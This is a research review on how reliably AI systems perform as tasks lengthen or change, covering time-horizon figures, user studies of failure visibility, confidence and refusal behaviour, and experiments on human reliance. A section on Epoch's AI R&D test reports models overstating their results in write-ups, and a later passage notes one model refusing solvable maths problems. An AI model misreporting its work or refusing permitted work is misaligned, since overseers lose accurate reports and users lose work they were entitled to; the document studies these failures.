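The forum user tdo (2025) quotes METR's figures for two models of that year in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For o3 the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Both models' success rates therefore declined more gently with task length than compounding errors would produce, and much more gently than a cliff.

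The table compares the two curves for GPT-5. The 99% and 20% figures in the last column come from extending METR's formula and are not published results.

| Chance of success | Task length with a constant error rate | Task length on METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 5 hours 18 minutes | about 12½ hours |

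A gentle decline is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability. If GPT-5 had a cliff just past two hours, a user could safely give it one-hour tasks. But on the fitted curve, it fails one in five tasks that take a person 25 minutes. The 30-second figure is only a rough guide, because METR doesn't estimate 99% horizons. Estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

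### What the average curve hides

GPT-5's failures near its 50% horizon are partly random and partly consistent. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeds in all six attempts on about a third, fails in all six on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success in every attempt, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

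In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that, across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks from METR's older collection, repeated attempts at a task had the same outcome far more often than independent attempts would. How long a task takes humans is evidently an incomplete guide to how hard it is for a model, since a model can often do one task but not another of equal length.

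Averaging over such a mixture of tasks can therefore explain why the ratio is below 0.32 if each task has its own constant error rate, or if each has a sharp limit and the limits are spread widely enough. Researchers can't easily distinguish these explanations using METR's data, because each task has only one length. They would need short and long versions of the same task to see how success declines with length.

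Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it used an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement. If some tasks listed at one hour take half an hour and others take two hours, a sharp fall in success at one hour will look gradual.

The slope is also hard to interpret because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with human time. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and o3 both fall within the range, where success hardly changes with task length. A small change in the data can therefore move either horizon by many minutes, so the ratios of 0.18 and 0.22 are imprecise. METR's formula also fits a single smooth slope through this range, which would make the decline on longer tasks look gentler than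 it is.

### Work that is harder to mark

METR describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and a newcomer can do them without knowing a company's history or other projects. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

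METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from the same period as the 27-hour horizon, so a long horizon on checkable tasks doesn't imply equal ability on work that can't be checked automatically.

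The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two results are compatible because work that satisfies two-thirds of the marking criteria can still be unusable. An employer who checked only whether the work was acceptable would see only failures, whereas the partial scores show how far short the work fell.

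Work inside AI companies also suggests much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from internal use at OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, the estimates were extrapolated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' work differed from METR's tasks. The comparison is a reason for caution in applying METR's horizons to other work, but it doesn't show how abruptly the models fail at that work.

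### A failure reported as a success

Epoch AI also tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The models tested had never seen the paper describing it. They could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

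GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They had prior exposure to that method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

This was a single research problem with no easier versions, so it can't show whether the models' ability ended abruptly. But it does show how a failure can go unnoticed. The models kept working, ran experiments and wrote up a plausible result, and a manager who read only the write-up would have thought the project had gone better than it had. Owen and Bye could measure the shortfall because they already had a better method for comparison. A company that wants a model to invent something new has no such method, so it has to examine the experiments to check the claims.

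*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar gap between doing the work and reaching a sound result. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Expert judges found the problem in both projects after the agents had finished.

### Visible and invisible failures in conversations

Researchers choose the tasks in tests like these, but Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied tasks that users chose themselves. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that anonymous users let researchers publish in return for free access.

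Potts and Sudhof drew about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025. They removed two large groups that would have distorted the results, one built on a viral recipe for image prompts and the other apparently produced by a chatbot in a gaming group. That left 20,969 conversations. The models in them, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, are all old now.

Language models labelled the conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's skill with AI in each one as minimal, low, moderate or high. Refining a request over several turns was one sign of skill, and passively accepting answers counted against the user. Three other models looked for signs of trouble, and one of them then judged whether the conversation contained a failure and whether that failure was visible.

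A failure is visible if the user openly reacts to it, for example by correcting the model. It is invisible if the conversation seems to end well but the user didn't get what they needed. In one type of invisible failure, the model confidently states something false and the user accepts it. In another, the model gives a competent answer to a slightly different question. In a third, the user simply leaves.

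Failures occurred in 64% of conversations with the most skilled users, compared with 24% for the least skilled. The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred among all conversations, calculated by multiplying these rates by each kind's reported share of failures.

| Share of all conversations | Minimal skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Only visible failure | 3% | 38% |
| Both kinds | under 1% | 12% |
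| Only invisible failure | 21% | 14% |
| No failure found | 76% | 36% |

Almost all of the extra failures among skilled users were therefore at least partly visible. Potts and Sudhof report that 86% of the least skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 22% for the most skilled, but the gap is smaller as a share of all conversations, at 21% and 14%. If conversations with both visible and invisible failures are included, the most skilled users had more invisible failures, at about 26%.

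Skilled users met more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Their tasks had an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled users. In a statistical model that controlled for complexity and conversation length, greater skill predicted more success. In a second model, failures on complex tasks were less likely to be visible, other things being equal. If so, users get less warning of failure as their requests become harder.

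Some of the link between skill and visibility comes from how Potts and Sudhof defined them. A user who challenges a wrong answer gets a higher skill rating, and the same challenge makes the failure visible. The ratings also apply to single conversations, so someone who questions a legal answer but accepts a recipe without checking it could appear in both groups. A model also can't determine from a transcript whether a silent user left with a wrong answer or had already found what they wanted. The percentages are therefore rough, though people who don't check answers plausibly miss more of the errors.

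### Driverless cars in a power cut

A physical system with a good record can also fail when conditions change. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Residents filmed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions and blocking traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

The company published its own account a few days later. Its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm its next move. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

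Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars. They can keep up with 19 a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than seven minutes to answer. The service now fails because of a small increase in demand, even though the cars cross junctions as well as before.

Neither a test of one car at one dark junction nor a record of small power cuts could have revealed this limit. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. The failure was easy to see because a stopped taxi blocks the road. This account comes from Waymo itself, and the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate without a count of the cars that got stuck.

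### Tasks that people never attempt

Records of use contain only the tasks people chose to give a system. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of routine requests and 10% of difficult ones. Its users have learned this, so only 2% of their requests are difficult, and the recorded success rate is about 93%. If a new user makes equal numbers of both kinds of request, the rate is about 53%. The model has the same cliff in both cases, but experienced users have mostly stopped making difficult requests.

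The effect can also hide progress, because people may give a better model harder work, which can keep the recorded failure rate the same or even raise it. The choice of task matters so much that Potts and Sudhof's skilled users failed more often overall, even though skill predicted success once task difficulty was taken into account.

Conversation records also leave out people who gave up on AI after a bad experience and those who never thought of using it for a particular job. A fixed set of test tasks is better in this respect because every model has to attempt the tasks that its users would have avoided.

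## Can people or software predict where a system will fail?

Users choose which tasks to give a system partly by guessing where it will succeed, and good guesses can keep them short of a capability cliff. Users who guess badly may see many failures even from a system that is usually right. People base these guesses on answers they have seen, how hard a task looks and their experience with the system. Software can add signals such as a confidence score or a separate program's estimate of the chance of success. These predictions matter most on unfamiliar tasks, where users have no past results to check.

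### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalize from one of a model's answers to another. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey, which didn't name any models, collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles.

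Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people use an answer they have seen to form expectations about another question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would produce a change. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, so people generalize in fairly regular ways. Wrong answers also seem to prompt more revisions than right ones. BERT's average predicted chance of a revised estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

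This way of generalizing can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models, both perfect at arithmetic. The first can't do anything else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. A user might correctly decide to use the first model only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do all kinds of maths. If the user has equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model is right every time it is used, while the second is wrong a third of the time.

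The researchers looked for this problem in real models by giving eight of them pairs of questions. They used BERT to estimate what a person would expect after seeing the first answer, then compared this with the model's second answer. A score of 1 means the expectations matched the model's answers perfectly. The columns in the table represent users who need to be at least 50%, 90% or 99% sure before they rely on a model. The more certainty a user needs, the more the score depends on questions the model gets wrong.

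| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

However, the reversal is small. The score in the last column mostly reflects how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. Judging by the scores, people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca roughly a 60% chance of success on the questions each model got wrong. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer. A cautious user could still see fewer errors from GPT-4 than from Alpaca. More clearly, expectations were too optimistic for cautious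 users of every model. Someone who always assumed a 50% chance of success would score 0.5 in every column, which is better than every score for users who need to be 90% or 99% sure.

These models are old, and people may have learned more about AI since the survey. But a single correct answer can mislead even a well-informed user, because the same model may fail on its next try. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of models as tools for medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one other.

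### How hard a question looks

People may also expect a model to fail on the questions they find hard themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this expectation on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and editing or reorganising information. The researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions were and placed every question on a scale from 0 to 100, where 70 means that people expect 70% of people to get it wrong.

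Models generally made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder. This is evidence that people can partly anticipate where models will do worse, and that AI failures have some relation to what humans find difficult.

Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch between what people find difficult and where models fail difficulty discordance, and it was mainly at the easy end. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the simplest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Because of this mismatch, people can use their sense of difficulty to compare the risks of two questions, but not to identify safe ones. For example, if a model's success rate falls from 85% on the easiest questions to 20% on the hardest, difficulty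 predicts failure well, but a user who needs 99% reliability can't find any questions easy enough.

In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right, and they often accepted wrong ones. They did this rarely enough for safe use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check. People could recognise the hardest questions, but they didn't reject more answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

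Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of some of the same problems in newer models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the failures continued but not how common they were. The best models of 2026 still made occasional mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, though far fewer than the LLaMA models had made on a very different set of easy questions. So the mismatch at the easy end has probably shrunk, but it hasn't disappeared.

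### Learning from experience

With practice, people can learn how often a system is right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, in random order. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about images. In each task's ten rounds, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

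The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. After each round, the rule changes the estimate by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here m is the current estimate, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of rounds so far, and n₀ is the strength of the person's initial belief, measured as a number of earlier observations. Suppose someone starts at 50% with an n₀ of 4, and the AI gets three of its ten answers right. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 36%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the rule. At that rate, this person would end at about 43%, above the AI's actual success rate of 30%.

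People also carried their expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That may be too strict, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But carrying expectations over misleads people when a system's skills are as uneven as in this experiment.

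The experiment made learning easier than it often is in practice, because participants saw the correct answer after every round. It placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so participants could learn the overall success rate but not which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn which cases a system gets wrong. The 45 participants used software that translated French recordings into English. For each sentence, they could accept the software's translation or request a professional one. A separate program then used the finished text to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with points deducted for each professional translation, and participants lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

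People with intermediate or fluent French got better over 16 questions at choosing which sentences to replace, but those with only basic French didn't, and tended to pay for more translations to be safe. Participants learned most easily from incomplete or unnatural sentences and from problems with unclear speech. They had the most trouble with topic-related errors, even though the system was less accurate on sports than on science. Han and colleagues suggest that people didn't easily recognise a passage's topic unless someone pointed it out. The sample was small, but the result fits a wider problem. People learn from failures they can see, and a fluent translation may give no sign that the system handles its subject badly.

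### Which boundaries people can learn

Some systems are easier to predict than others, and not always because their code is simpler. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Participants saw political posts ranked by one algorithm, without an explanation of how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

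Participants made the best predictions when the idea behind the algorithm came to mind readily (available), formed a single concept (compact), and was understood by the person in a way that matched what the algorithm computed (aligned). When an algorithm failed any of these conditions, predictions were close to chance. People could predict even a large language model's rankings when all three conditions held, but they couldn't predict some algorithms that did little more than count words.

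The same conditions may help explain which failures people can anticipate. Bhatia's puzzle model failed on nearly finished boards. That pattern is short to describe and easy to understand, but few people would think of it, because those boards look the easiest. Applying the findings to failures goes beyond what the experiment tested. Participants predicted rankings rather than mistakes, and Popowski and colleagues note that spotting an AI's errors is a different task.

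Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied what people learn about a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In their 2019 experiments, as Han and colleagues describe them, participants decided whether an object was defective and could accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. They earned money for correct decisions and faced a steep penalty for wrong ones, so they had reason to learn when the system was likely to be wrong.

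What people learn about where a system fails can become outdated when developers change the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses this problem. Suppose an inspection system checks 100 parts and is wrong about all ten shiny ones and right about the 90 dull ones. An inspector who knows this checks the shiny parts by hand, so every final decision is correct. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but its five errors are now all on dull parts. The inspector still checks only the shiny ones, so five wrong decisions get through.

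The update halved the system's errors but made the final result worse, because it introduced mistakes where the inspector had learned to trust the system. A backward-compatible update would avoid new errors on cases that the old version got right. Developers may have to give up some overall accuracy to do this. Otherwise, they need to tell users what has changed so that users can learn where the system now fails.

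### Confidence and refusals

A model can also estimate its own chance of answering a question correctly. Software can calculate this number from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or the model can state it in words.

A useful confidence score must be well calibrated and must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The model in the earlier example does well on routine requests and badly on difficult ones, and its recorded success rate is 93% because its users rarely make difficult requests. If it reports 93% confidence every time, its average confidence matches its record, but users can't use the score to tell the two kinds of request apart. For a new user who makes equal numbers of both, the reported confidence is about 40 percentage points too high.

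Bhatia's puzzle model and the Go program KataGo both stayed highly confident as they failed in positions unlike those they had trained on. Both are specialised programs, so their results don't show how well confidence scores work in language models. Zhou and colleagues warn that training language models with human feedback can damage their calibration.

A simpler signal is whether the model declines to answer. The 2024 study counted refusals, evasive replies and text that didn't answer the question as avoidance. Models trained only to predict text often avoided questions, but mainly by producing irrelevant text rather than by identifying questions they couldn't answer. Models further trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more answers that were plausible but wrong. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question.

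This change can increase the number of errors users see, even as a model gets better. Suppose that out of 100 questions, an older model answers 60 correctly, avoids 30 and gets 10 wrong. A newer one answers 75 correctly, avoids 2 and gets 23 wrong, more than twice as many as the older model.

Declining to answer would help most on questions that a model is likely to get wrong, but models rarely declined much more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers contributed to this by penalizing hedged or uncertain answers in training. If so, developers could also train models to decline more often when they can't answer a question correctly.

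More recent tests show that models can decline to answer, but not always when they should. Most of the models in Golsefid's experiment overlooked impossible premises, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many scrambled maths problems that did have an answer. Whether a model declined seems to have depended on the kind of question, and didn't reliably indicate whether the model could solve it.

### Warnings that people have to interpret

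Some software checks how familiar an input is, which should make it well suited to finding cases outside the training data. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI system's assessments of skin lesions alongside a reliability score from 0 to 100. Software calculated this score by comparing the system's internal response to each image with its responses to training images. In one case, the system gave a melanoma score of 98, but the reliability score was only 11.

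The 418 participants, who were not medical experts, each judged 15 cases. Their trust did not become better calibrated as they went on, but they never found out whether the system's assessments were correct, so they had little chance to learn. Because everyone saw the reliability score, the experiment couldn't show whether people would have done worse without it. Calibration depended much more on which set of 15 cases people saw than on what the researchers had told them beforehand.

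Han and colleagues tested a more specific warning that highlighted likely errors in the translations. People who saw the highlights got 70.0% of the questions right, compared with 64.6% for those without extra help. But their average score was lower, at 38.5 points compared with 46.9, because they often paid to replace any highlighted sentence. The highlights didn't help people tell which errors mattered, even though they came from software that had access to a correct English version of the recording, which ordinary users wouldn't have.

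A third group, which saw the software's transcript of the original speech, got 68.0% right and had the highest average score, 49.8. A transcript can show that a translation went wrong because the software transcribed a word incorrectly. The transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French most, but each group had only 15 people.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Another approach uses a separate program to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built such a program from ratings of what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above", for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. A 19th rating measures how hard it is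 to guess the answer. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models and recorded which ones each model got right. For each model, they trained a predictor on the ratings and results. GPT-4o rates each new question, and the predictor turns the 19 ratings into a probability that its model will succeed.

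*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), in the version published in *Nature*, rates questions by how much they demand of different abilities. It defines a model's ability on each scale as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. A small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. It was tested on two benchmarks that people describe as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model got 90.5% right on GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and 13.3% right on a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5.

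The success curves in the 2025 paper were steep for some demands, such as attention and searching, and flatter for others, such as knowledge of social science. The steeper the curve, the better a model's ability level predicts its success on individual questions. But each curve combines many tasks, so a steep one doesn't prove that any single task has a capability cliff.

The main test was how well the predictor separated successes from failures. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compared the predictor based on demand ratings with one based on the words in the question and with a language model they had trained to predict success from the full text. To test the predictors on unfamiliar material, they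 left whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data.

| Predictor based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

All three predictors did worse on unfamiliar material, but the one based on demand ratings held up best. The word-based predictor was slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, so patterns that had helped on familiar questions became misleading. The demand-based predictor also remained fairly well calibrated, with the average gap between its predicted probabilities and actual success rates rising from about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to 4 on new benchmarks.

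For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which got 84% of all the questions right, the AUROC of the demand-based predictor fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. By a rough calculation, a user who wants to catch 80% of o1's failures would also have to reject about 26% of its correct answers on familiar tasks and about 52% on new benchmarks. This assumes that the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. If o1 also got 84% right on the new benchmarks, about 7% of the answers the user kept there would be wrong, compared with 16% if they kept everything.

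Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will perform on unfamiliar tasks. That is close to the 2025 AUROC scores for these models on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On new benchmarks, the scores were 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC also isn't the share of predictions that are correct, so there is reason to treat the 88% figure with caution.

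Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the predictor's training data. The training questions didn't cover every combination of demands, and few were hard enough to make the strongest models fail. They expect broader data to help, but that remains a hypothesis. Even the new benchmarks consisted of text questions with answers that can be marked, so they resembled the training data much more than many real jobs do.

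Demand ratings have also had mixed results in a different setting. *Beyond the high score* (2025) used them to predict how AI systems would perform in a test with several agents. For most systems, the predictions were better than assuming the average score, but for several, the ratings had little predictive power. The study suggests that the ratings may have missed something important about the tasks, or that other factors affected the results.

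This approach may work especially poorly on a jagged frontier, because questions with similar ratings can have very different results. The questions about going to the car wash and the coffee shop both require everyday knowledge and very little reasoning. If GPT-4o's ratings don't account for the fact that the car has to be at the car wash, they may be almost identical for the two questions, and the predicted chances of success will be almost the same. More examples of such failures could help only if the ratings also captured what makes the questions different.

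## Deciding when to rely on a system with hidden limits

People have to decide whether to use a system's output even when nobody can reliably say where it will fail. The decision depends on how often the system is wrong, how much harm its errors do, how much effort checking takes, and whether the user can tell risky tasks from safe ones.

### The value of seeing the edge

Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right. A correct result adds 1 point, an uncorrected error subtracts 10, and checking a result subtracts 0.3. A check always finds and fixes any error.

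| What the user does | Calculation | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every result unchecked | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 | −0.1 |
| Doesn't use the system | | 0 |
| Checks every result | 1 − 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Checks only a recognizable tenth of tasks that contains all the errors | 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.97 |

The system has the same error rate in every row where it is used. In the last row it has a sharp edge, because it is always right on nine tenths of the tasks and always wrong on the rest. The user can also tell which side of the edge a task is on. If the errors were scattered at random, the user could do no better than check everything. A system with a sharp, visible edge can therefore be safer than one that makes the same number of errors in unpredictable places.

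A sharp edge that the user can't see has no such advantage, and it becomes worse than scattered errors if the work shifts toward tasks beyond it. If half of the tasks now lie beyond the edge, unchecked use yields −4.5 per task. The value would have stayed at −0.1 if errors were scattered evenly over every kind of task.

The same numbers give a rule for single tasks. If the chance of an error is e, an unchecked result is worth (1 − e) − 10e, or 1 − 11e, and a checked one is worth 0.7. Checking is better when e is above 0.3/11, or about 2.7%, which includes tasks that the system gets right 97% of the time.

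Imperfect warnings can be less useful than they seem. The predictor built from demand ratings could flag about 80% of o1's failures on familiar tasks, but it would also flag about 26% of the correct answers. If the user in the example had a warning that good and checked only the flagged results, checking would subtract 0.09 per task and errors would still get through on 2% of tasks. The average value would be 0.69, slightly worse than the 0.7 from checking everything. If each error subtracted only 3, the warning would raise the average value from 0.7 to 0.83.

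### The consultants' experiment

The experiment that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" shows what can happen when skilled people use AI beyond limits they can't see. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group and used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. The researchers randomly divided the consultants between two sets of tasks. Within each set, some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts.

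In one set, 385 consultants received 18 tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this work well. The other 373 consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

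The researchers designed the brand task so that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would struggle without a lot of guidance. They pretested both sets several times to make sure each fell on the intended side of the frontier.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
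| Brand task: time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The paper's summary reports a 19% fall in accuracy on the brand task, but this means 19 percentage points. Together, the two groups with AI were right about 65% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the group without it, a relative fall of about 23%.

The last row of the table shows that graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often.

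The prompt overview slightly improved quality on the shoe tasks but seems to have worsened results on the brand task, though the gap between the two AI groups on that task could be due to chance. If the harm is real, teaching people to use a tool may make them rely on it more without helping them see where it fails.

The researchers tested only one task outside the frontier and picked it for its difficulty, so the experiment can't show how often consultants' real work falls outside the frontier. They didn't test easier or harder versions of the task, so it also can't show how steeply GPT-4's performance fell. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears. The finding about people is more likely to last. Many of the consultants accepted a plausible wrong analysis, even though the work was familiar and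 recognition and bonuses were at stake.

### How people respond to errors they can see

The consultants had little chance to learn where GPT-4 went wrong. The quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) had more of a chance, because they could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail over several rounds. The study covered 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. For one type of question, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before making a final choice.

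The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is higher than the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking a correct agent when there was one. People and agents together therefore did better than either could alone.

Teams rarely over-relied on agents, giving up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time. They missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, but this under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the agents had confirmed the team's wrong answer. When people and agents disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score worked barely better than chance.

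On another type of question, agents could answer without asking unless the team had muted them. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on. Together, the teams got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have allowed, but 73% of the decisions to mute came too late. Users who learn where a system's limits are only from its mistakes in live use can't avoid those first mistakes.

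Teams improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the correct one 27% of the time at first and 75% of the time by the end. The study is a favourable case because the players were experts in their own field and saw results quickly. Committing to an answer before seeing the agents' answers may have protected them from over-reliance, but the study can't establish that because it had no comparison group that saw the agents' answers first.

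In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found little sign that people abandon a system that fails on easy tasks, even though such errors look absurd. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

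The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the tool kept the same success rate, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. People therefore bid too little for the tool that made only one error and reacted too weakly to the number of errors. They may also have doubted their own ability to write a prompt, which would have lowered every bid.

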